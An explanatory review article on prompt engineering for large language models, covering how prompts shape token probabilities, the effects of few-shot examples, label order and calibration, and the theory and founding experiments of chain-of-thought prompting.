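# Prompt engineering for large language models: what the evidence shows about its reliability and limits

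## What is prompt engineering, and how is its effect measured?

Prompt engineering is the practice of changing a large language model's prompt, rather than the model itself, to get better answers. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including any instructions, examples and documents as well as the question. *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, defines prompt engineering as the process of finding effective prompts for a task (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Someone who rewords a request to a chatbot after a poor answer is doing prompt engineering, and so is a company that tries twenty versions of an instruction on a thousand customer emails before choosing one.

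### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model computes how likely each possible next token in a text is. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software splits the text into them before the model runs. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Each new token therefore depends on the prompt and the reply so far.

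The pick is usually random, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. With scores u and temperature τ, the probability of token i is

exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A low temperature favours the most probable word. In the example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Experimenters often set the temperature to 0, which by convention means always taking the most probable token. Commercial models can still answer the same prompt differently at this setting, though in theory the reply should always be the same. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each of 198 questions to two OpenAI models 100 times at temperature 0, and on many questions the models were right on some attempts and wrong on others.

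Changing the prompt changes the probabilities the model produces at every step, but it does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. This lets one model do many jobs. For example, a program can classify an opinion by supplying "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probability of "positive" with that of "negative". Plain instructions also work, because developers train most models further on requests paired with suitable responses, a stage known as instruction tuning.

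The same question can reach a model in many forms. Here are four.

| Form | The whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain question (zero-shot) | A pack holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 packs and gives away 7 pens. How many pens are left? |
| Two solved examples first (few-shot) | A box holds 6 eggs. Tom buys 2 boxes and breaks 1 egg. How many eggs are left? 11. A tray holds 8 cups. Ana fills 3 trays and drops 4 cups. How many cups are left? 20. A pack holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 packs and gives away 7 pens. How many pens are left? |
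| Request to reason (chain-of-thought) | A pack holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 packs and gives away 7 pens. How many pens are left? Let's think step by step. |
| Expert role (persona prompt) | You are an experienced mathematics teacher. A pack holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 packs and gives away 7 pens. How many pens are left? |

The right answer is 29 each time. The two solved examples make a bare number a very likely continuation. "Let's think step by step" makes the model likely to write a calculation, such as "3 packs of 12 make 36", and the 36 is then part of the text from which it computes its next tokens. The effect of the sentence about the teacher is less obvious, since it contains nothing that helps with the sum.

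### From GPT-3 to a catalogue of 58 techniques

Before 2020, people usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, or further training on thousands of labelled examples, which changes the model's weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and gave it every task purely as text. They tested it with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one solved example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). With examples, GPT-3 occasionally matched or beat fine-tuned models, and anyone who could write a paragraph could now adapt a model. The term "prompt engineering" appeared in 2021.

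The number of techniques grew quickly. *A Systematic Survey of Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (February 2024) covered more than 29. Four months later, *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) drew on 1,565 papers and counted 58 techniques for text alone, which fall into six groups. Zero-shot techniques change the instruction, for example by assigning a role, and few-shot techniques concern the choice and order of solved examples. Thought generation includes chain-of-thought prompting. In decomposition, the model answers smaller questions that together solve the large one. Ensembling means collecting several answers and usually keeping the most frequent, and self-criticism means asking the model to check and revise its own answer.

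The 58 techniques in the catalogue are less varied than their number suggests. One just repeats the question after the words "Read the question again:". Another replaces "Let's think step by step" with a longer sentence about first devising a plan. Inclusion in the catalogue also doesn't mean that a technique works. Schulhoff and colleagues write that "we make no claims to the validity of the presented techniques" and warn that a technique may not transfer to other models, problems or datasets.

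### How researchers measure a gain

The usual test of a technique runs on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The experimenter writes a template, the fixed wording and layout into which a program inserts each question in turn, and counts the share of correct answers, the accuracy. A second run without the technique supplies the baseline. Then

gain = accuracy with the technique − accuracy in the baseline

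in percentage points. Suppose a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly when it receives them plainly and 152 with a request to reason. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, a gain of 6 points. A paper could also describe this as 9% more correct answers or 20% fewer errors, so it pays to check which figure an author is quoting.

A six-point gain on 200 questions is weak evidence. If the two runs count as independent samples, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.76 × 0.24/200), or about ±9 points, so the true gain could be zero. Comparing the runs question by question usually narrows the margin. It also shows how many answers improved and how many got worse, which the average doesn't show. A net gain of 12 correct answers may consist of 12 improvements, or of 40 improvements and 28 new mistakes.

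Every such number depends on four choices: the model, the questions, the baseline and the scoring.

The effect of a prompting technique can change even between versions of one product. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) compared successive models on programming work in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*. In newer GPT models, structured prompting helped less than before or made results worse, while the Chinese Qwen models still benefited substantially from solved examples. One likely reason for such shifts is the spread of reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out reasoning before the answer, so prompts that request reasoning are asking for something these models already do.

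Meincke and colleagues compared prompts that opened with "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question" on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the two openings differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole set, the researchers found no significant difference for that model. A test on only a handful of questions could therefore have favored either opening. Even a complete benchmark may cover only one kind of work. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the reasons published gains are hard to compare, along with differences in models, metrics and settings.

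Of the four, the baseline is where a comparison most easily goes wrong. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer too. They therefore separate a requested baseline, in which the experimenter asks for the answer alone, from a forced baseline, in which the experimenter starts the model's reply and cuts it off after a few words. Baseline scores also vary with the prompt's wording. When Schulhoff and colleagues tested a few techniques, they ran the baseline six times, with three phrasings of the instruction and two layouts of the question, which gives a range instead of a single score that could be high or low by chance.

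Scoring requires a rule for what counts as correct. Ariel and colleagues used a strict rule, which required the answer to be in a set format, and a looser one that also accepted right answers in the wrong format. A technique that only teaches the model the format will show a gain under the strict rule and little or no gain under the looser one. When a model answers each question many times, scoring also requires a threshold for how many of those answers must be right. Meincke and colleagues collected 100 answers to each question and applied three thresholds. On the same set of answers, GPT-4o beat random guessing by 5 points when all 100 had to be right, which is within the range of chance, by 11 points when 90 had to be right, and by 22 points when 51 did. Whether a technique appeared to work also depended on the threshold. Including a sentence that prescribed the form of the answer raised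 GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points when all 100 answers had to be right, but by a statistically negligible 1.5 points when a majority was enough.

There is no settled standard for measuring a prompt's effect. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST (open until March 2026), describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

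A fair test also needs a held-out set, meaning questions that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. Without one, a prompt may score well because its author kept adjusting it to the test questions. In a case study by Schulhoff and colleagues, an experienced prompt engineer spent about 20 hours and 47 steps on a prompt for spotting a sense of entrapment, a warning sign of suicidal crisis, in online posts. He worked with 121 labelled posts, while 100 more were held in reserve. His best prompt reached an F1 score of 0.53; F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed posts and false alarms. That prompt contained an email about the project, accidentally pasted in twice. Removing the duplicate lowered the score to 0.45, and so did changing the names in the email. An automatic prompt-search program then scored 0.548 on the reserved posts, far ahead of his prompts there, so his best prompt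 must have scored well below 0.53 on posts he had not fitted it to.

### Technique or trial and error?

Episodes like the doubled email divide opinion on what prompt engineering is. One view is that it is a set of techniques that a careful person can learn and apply. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) takes this view. Written for life scientists, it reduces the 58 techniques to six core ones and encourages researchers to move from "opportunistic prompting" to systematic practice. Its table of published results includes failures as well as successes. Adding twenty solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy on a histopathology classification task from 40% to 90%, whereas telling the model to act as a physics expert left accuracy on GPQA Diamond at about 30%. But the results come from different studies with different models and baselines, so the table cannot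 show which technique is better, or whether any of them would help a reader's own model.

The other view is that prompting is trial and error, and that its results do not carry over to the next model or task. *Context Engineering* (2026) calls it "a craft, not an engineering discipline", though it also rejects the idea that prompt engineering is dead. Some of the strongest evidence for this view comes from a study of software research, *What Survives the Next Model?* (2026). It took 35 papers from a leading 2026 conference, each proposing an elaborate tool built around a language model, and compared the tools with a newer model given a single, automatically written prompt. The single prompt won in 37% to 63% of cases. Because the single prompt was used with a newer model, this does not prove that the tools were useless when they were built, but it does suggest that much of their advantage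 lasted about a year.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) think that this quarrel has given prompting an undeservedly bad name. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for the wording that scores best on one model and task, from prompt science, the use of prompts to find and confirm regularities in a model's behaviour. They compare prompt science to behavioural science and see it as a complement to the study of a model's internal workings. One of their examples uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. By varying the task in the prompt, without looking inside the model, researchers found that a model could decode these ciphers but had trouble encoding text with them, and that it did much better with shifts that are common on the internet.

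Holtzman and Tan answer the standard objections with uneven success. The first is that tiny changes in a prompt can alter the output. They reply that this sensitivity is itself evidence of what influences a model, which is reasonable for a researcher but doesn't help someone who needs consistent answers. The second is prompt hacking, in which researchers adjust a study's prompts until the output supports the result they want. Holtzman and Tan respond that a model only ever works together with some prompt, so a better score with a better prompt is a real ability of the combined system. This holds if the aim is to find out what the system can do and the score comes from a held-out set, but it does not justify trying thirty prompts and reporting the one that agreed with the hypothesis. The third is that findings about prompts do not transfer between models. They answer that solved examples and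 chain-of-thought prompting have worked across model families once the models were large enough. They offer no new measurements for that claim, and the losses that Rudyk and colleagues found in newer GPT models are a reason not to extend it to current models without a fresh test.

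## How do examples in a prompt change the answers?

Few-shot prompting puts solved examples of a task into the prompt, ahead of the question the model is to answer. Suppose a program has to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Whoever sets it up picks a few reviews, labels them by hand and inserts each into a fixed template. The new review goes last, in the same template, with its label missing. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a prompt of this kind with two examples:

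> Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Input: Amazing. Sentiment:

The program then compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token and picks the more likely one. For the next review, it replaces only "Amazing." and keeps the same examples. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning.

Brown and colleagues established the method of putting examples in the prompt using GPT-3, and the gain varied widely between tasks. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 14.4% with no examples to 25.3% with one and 41.5% with a longer list. On TriviaQA, also a set of factual questions, it rose only from 64.3% to 71.2%. They tentatively suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of its answers, were unlike the model's training text, so the model had more to learn from the examples.

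### What the examples convey

Examples show a model what the task is, which labels are allowed, what form the answer takes and what sort of text to expect. The form alone can matter a great deal. In LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a model gives some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the items as fill-in-the-blank sentences and put solved ones first. GPT-3 then scored 86.4%, against 76.2% without examples. With a single example, which was not enough to establish the pattern, it scored 72.5%. In the smallest version of the model, the new format lowered accuracy by almost 20 points.

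Labelling the examples correctly mattered less than one might expect in a study by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, so that "Beautiful film." might carry the label "Negative". They used six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and 16 examples per prompt. They ran every model in two ways, predicting the label from the text and predicting the text from each possible label. Prompts with correctly labelled examples generally beat prompts with no examples by a clear margin. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered scores by between 0 and 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

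Other changes hurt performance more. When Min and colleagues kept the labels but took the example texts from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. Listing only texts or only labels worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mostly help a model apply something it already learned in training.

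There are exceptions to these averages, some of which Min and colleagues report themselves. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered the score of one model, GPT-J, by nearly 14 points. The researchers also tested the two largest models, including GPT-3, on only six of the 26 datasets.

### When models do follow the labels

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment and disagreed with its conclusion. Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks highest, so it can stay the same even when the model gives the right label a much lower probability. They therefore measured that probability, adding examples until the prompt was full. In nearly every case where examples helped, random labels lowered it. For the largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, the average log-likelihood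 on film reviews fell by 0.51, which amounts to multiplying the probability of the right label by about 0.6. The drop grew with the number of examples and the size of the model, whereas Min and colleagues had stopped at 16 examples and tested only one model with more than 20 billion weights.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. The model had to identify who wrote each message in a private conversation between two of the researchers. LLaMa-2 models did significantly better than guessing, so a model can learn a new relationship between texts and labels from the prompt alone.

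A harder test flips the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews are labeled "Negative" and negative reviews "Positive". The scoring still uses the true labels, so a model that followed its examples perfectly would score 0%. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, averaged the results over several two-label tasks, with 16 examples per label. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. Small models barely changed their answers.

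Training, as well as size, affects how a model responds to flipped labels. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but the versions also trained to follow instructions never scored below chance. Small open models also tend not to follow flipped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples from a set of film reviews. It scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so the flipped examples confused the model without teaching it the reversed rule. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise reports very poor results from examples alone when the answers were swapped on a yes-or-no task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Further training on the examples worked much better.

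A few examples may not override a word's usual meaning. This matters to anyone who uses ordinary words in a special sense, such as a company whose "urgent" category excludes most of what a stranger would call urgent. A made-up label could be safer with a large model. When Jerry Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", large models lost very little accuracy, though small ones lost a lot.

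### Two accounts of the mechanism

In 2022 Xie and colleagues proposed, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, that a model uses examples to infer which task is meant. Training text comes in many kinds, and predicting the next word well requires working out which kind the present text belongs to. A prompt with examples offers the same sort of evidence. In symbols,

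P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, question) × P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the text might represent. Suppose that the candidates are labelling a review's sentiment and naming the film's genre, with odds of 1 to 9 before any examples, and that each example is ten times as probable if the task is sentiment. Two examples multiply the odds by 100, and the probability of the sentiment task rises from 10% to 92%.

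This would explain why random labels often do little harm. "Beautiful film. Sentiment: Negative" is mislabelled, but it is still far more likely to come from a sentiment-labelling task than from a genre-labelling one. Reversed labelling is rare in ordinary text, so the model gives it a very low probability at first and needs more examples to adopt it. On this account, enough examples should always overcome that low starting probability. But Kossen and colleagues found that performance usually levelled off when the labels went against what the model had learned in training, so the account is at best incomplete.

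Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, extend the idea to written instructions and ask how many examples an instruction is worth. In their test task, the answer is a weighted sum of d input numbers plus random noise with a variance of 1, and the unknown is the set of weights. An instruction gives each weight to within a standard deviation τ, and its precision is c = 1/τ². The best possible predictor then has an average squared error of d/c from the instruction alone. From t examples alone, starting with almost no knowledge, its error is d/(t − d − 1). The two errors are equal when

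t = c + d + 1

With five weights and a precision of 100, the instruction is worth about 106 examples. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the instruction belongs to another task, it is worth fewer than five, however precise it is, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. Examples can show this, and once the prompt contains 100 of them, the same instruction is worth about 83 more.

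Without reasoning, every language model that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far too little use of a very precise instruction, but with reasoning most came close to the best predictor. The task is artificial, and nobody can directly measure how precise an instruction such as "write this as an accountant would" is. Still, the result is a reason to combine a clear instruction with a few examples when the instruction might be out of date or ambiguous.

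*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, studies attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier token counts towards predicting the next one. Some of these, called induction heads, copy patterns. If "Negative" came after "Sentiment:" earlier in the prompt and the text reaches "Sentiment:" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Negative". Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form at the point in training where models abruptly improve at using earlier text. The evidence that the heads cause this improvement is strong for small models and indirect for large ones. It also concerns prediction late in a long text, which is a broader ability than labelling reviews. The two accounts are compatible, since inferring the task describes what the model achieves and induction heads may be part of how it does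 so.

### Order, balance and calibration

GPT-3 tended to repeat the labels that appeared most often or most recently in the prompt, as a model that copies patterns might. Zhao and colleagues gave a version with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and tried all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In one prompt with two examples, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review first.

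They traced much of this to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to give the label that is most common among the examples. Recency bias is a tendency to give labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. With three positive examples followed by one negative, the model answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of the reviews, although half of them were positive. The biases also affected answers to factual questions. Half of the model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the examples, when only a quarter should have. The model was also more likely to answer with words that are common in training text. On a topic-labelling task with equal numbers of each topic, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

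Lu, Bartolo and colleagues studied the order of examples separately in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022). They also found large swings in performance, and an order that worked well for one model often failed with another, so there is no standard list of good orders to use.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no extra labelled data. They put a meaningless input in place of the new review and read off the model's lean. With "N/A" instead of "Amazing." in the prompt above, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%, where an unbiased model would give 50% each. The correction, which they call contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input. Take a review for which the model gives 55% to "Positive" and 45% to "Negative":

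| Label | Probability for the review | Probability for "N/A" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.55 | 0.618 | 0.89 |
| Negative | 0.45 | 0.382 | 1.18 |

The corrected answer is "Negative". With two labels, calibration amounts to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three meaningless inputs. With four examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on a news-topic task from 61.0% to 85.9%. On film reviews, where that model already scored 93.6%, it added less than a percentage point. Calibration requires the probability of every label, which a chat window does not show.

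Newer models still have these biases to some degree. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested five small open models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt held a single example, its label affected the accuracy of most of the models. A few examples covering all the labels worked as well as a longer list, or better. Balancing the labels and trying more than one order is therefore an easy precaution for anyone using a small model.

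### The character between the examples

Even the character that separates one example from the next can affect a model's answers. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 30 separators, including the usual line break, while keeping the examples and questions the same. They used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects.

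| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average over 30 separators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 52.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 65.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 60.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 78.6% | 69.3% |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models at the top of the ranking by choosing the separator. The spread for GPT-4o is a poor guide to the effect of a typical choice, although it looks the most alarming. The question mark produced the model's lowest score and accounts for more than half of the variance across all 30 separators. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spread was 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.6 for Llama-3.1-70B.

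A test of the model's attention offers a partial explanation of why the separator between examples matters. Su and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of words with their values and asked for the value of one word, a task close to the copying that induction heads do. Attention to the relevant word was 25% higher when line breaks separated the entries than when spaces did, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% across separators. Naming the separator in the instructions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%. Few people would separate examples with a question mark, and the line break most people use was among the best choices, so the study matters more for published comparisons, where an arbitrary detail of the template could decide which model wins. Models are also sensitive to other details of a prompt's layout.

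### Where examples stop helping

Models now accept prompts hundreds of times longer than GPT-3 could, so prompts can include far more examples. In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples, which they called many-shot in-context learning. They reported large gains over few-shot prompts on many tasks, and found that many examples could override preferences from training that a few could not. Su and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Bertsch and colleagues, in which the order of the examples mattered much less once there were hundreds.

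Longer prompts do not always improve performance. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. When models had to learn a pattern from observations in the prompt, their performance declined as the input grew, and many open models could not use the observations effectively. Anyone with a thousand examples should therefore compare several prompt lengths on a held-out set before paying to send all of them with every question.

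Examples have become much less useful for mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that contained worked solutions with prompts that only asked the model to reason step by step. It tested open models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 on GSM8K (1,319 school word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). Once the scoring was corrected, the plain request did as well as eight worked solutions, or better, in most comparisons with strong models. The worked solutions had seemed to help on GSM8K because the original scoring script took the last number in each reply as the answer, while the prompt told the model to put its answer in a box. The examples led models to write their answers in a form the script could read.

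Established methods for selecting the most useful examples made no real difference, and solutions written by stronger models improved results at most slightly over the plain request. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" did not worsen the results of the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, which suggests that it made little use of them. Older or weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, gained substantially from worked solutions, so the earlier findings in favour of such examples were probably right for the models of their time.

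Adding examples to a prompt can change which questions a model gets right while barely changing its accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 questions wrong both times. The examples fixed 92 answers and spoiled 91. Cheng and colleagues, who ran each prompt once, attributed these changes to incidental effects of the examples on the model's working.

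Examples can worsen the answers of reasoning models. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, its developers reported that few-shot prompts consistently made the model's results worse, though they gave no figures. They advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model that has not yet had its final training as an assistant, suggests a possible reason. Longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised the model's scores on a standard mathematics test, but on harder problems the examples could limit how long it reasoned, so its developers left them out for those problems. However, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse on the hard problems without examples.

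Current models still gain from examples when the task is unfamiliar and they have to answer immediately. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested models on an artificial puzzle in which fruit names stand for points on a graph, and the model must name the point two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus had to reply with one word, with their reasoning turned off or down, after seeing 0, 2, 8 or 32 solved examples. The stronger models improved substantially, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 examples. Strong models learn little from a worked solution in school mathematics because their training covers the subject thoroughly, but the rules of an invented puzzle, or of one company's filing system, have to come from the prompt.

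## Why does writing out reasoning help on some tasks and hurt on others?

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its working before it answers. This can help because a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, chooses each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. If the reply has to begin with the answer, the model has to do all the calculation in a single pass.

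When a model writes out its working, later passes can use that text. Suppose a model has 50 layers, and count each layer as one operation. A direct answer can depend on at most 50 operations in sequence, while an answer that follows 40 tokens of working can depend on about 2,000. The working also stores intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold within a single pass.

In the sum 4,786 + 3,217 = 8,003, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the two numbers. Because 6 + 7 exceeds 9, a 1 carries into the tens, which causes a carry into the hundreds and another into the thousands. Without that first carry, the answer would begin with 7. A model that answers at once has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit, whereas a model that shows its working can start from the right.

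| Column | Written step | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 + 7 = 13, write 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, write 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, write 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, write 8 | none |

Each line takes one small addition and a look at the line above.

### What the theory proves

Addition is a mild case, because all the carries can be found at once, and a model may learn such a shortcut in training. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of problem that probably have no shortcut, long arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer all such problems directly once they are long enough, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's length. The proof assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which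 is unproved but widely believed. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and NC¹ contains those that simple circuits can solve when the number of layers grows slowly with the input.

A small transformer can solve these problems at any length if it writes out its working. Five layers are enough for the arithmetic expressions and four for the equations. The model does one operation per line, so (2 + 3) × (7 − 4) becomes 5 × (7 − 4), then 5 × 3, then 15.

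Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on these two tasks and two others. Three-layer models trained on written-out reasoning were almost always right, while models trained only on answers mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. A three-layer model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

How much working a problem needs is the subject of Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If n is the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before answering, their main result is

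TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) tokens of working, and the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. TIME counts the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The left half means that a transformer can imitate any such machine at a cost of one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, and the transformer reconstructs the machine's memory from these records. The right half sets a limit on what a given amount of working can achieve.

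| Length of the working | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | Little more, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that benefits |
| About n tokens | Following any process with a fixed set of states, such as tracking five cups while someone swaps them |
| About n² tokens | Deciding whether a route along one-way streets connects two places |
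| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a summary of the theory, likewise reports that essentially every known result places transformers that answer without writing out their reasoning inside the complexity class TC⁰.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a model may not learn to use its steps effectively. Feng and colleagues leave open why a particular phrase in the prompt leads a model to write out its reasoning and why larger models do this better. The theorems also concern inputs that grow ever longer, so a user cannot infer from them whether a particular model needs to write out its reasoning for a particular question.

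The theory also doesn't show that the reasoning has to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes models that run the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. Repeating the layers also adds sequential steps, and by some measures it is more powerful than written reasoning.

*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues, more sceptically, that a prompt for reasoning merely constrains the model to imitate the form of reasoning in its training data. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a model that correctly imitates long addition line by line will get the sum right. They differ on unfamiliar problems, where imitation should fail, but problems with one to three extra operations are not unfamiliar enough to decide between them.

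### The founding experiments

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the technique widely known. For most of their arithmetic tests, the Google researchers wrote eight solved examples by hand and put them in the prompt. They compared ordinary few-shot prompting, where each example gave only the answer, with prompts that included a few sentences of working before each answer. They tested five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on arithmetic, commonsense questions and puzzles with letters or coins.

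| Model | Task | Examples with answers only | Examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | School word problems (GSM8K) | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | School word problems (GSM8K) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | School word problems (GSM8K) | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | One-step word problems | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | Yes-or-no questions needing several facts (StrategyQA) | 68.6% | 77.8% |
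| GPT-3, 175 billion | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 79.5% | 73.5% |

The results fit the mechanism fairly well. Writing out reasoning helped most on problems with several steps and made no difference to PaLM's scores on one-step problems. It lowered the scores of small models, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The lower scores on everyday knowledge were an early sign that the technique does not suit every task.

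Wei and colleagues also tested why the working helped, using LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights. On GSM8K, it scored 6.5% in the baseline and 14.3% with working. When the examples contained a row of dots instead of working, which gave the model more tokens to process but nowhere to record a result, it scored 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not help. When the working came after the answer, the score was 6.1%, which counts against the idea that worked examples help merely by activating relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation before the answer gave 5.4%, though it helped on simpler problems, where the equation follows directly from the question.

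The wording of the examples mattered too. Two of the researchers could not write reasoning steps that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote steps that let the model do it perfectly.

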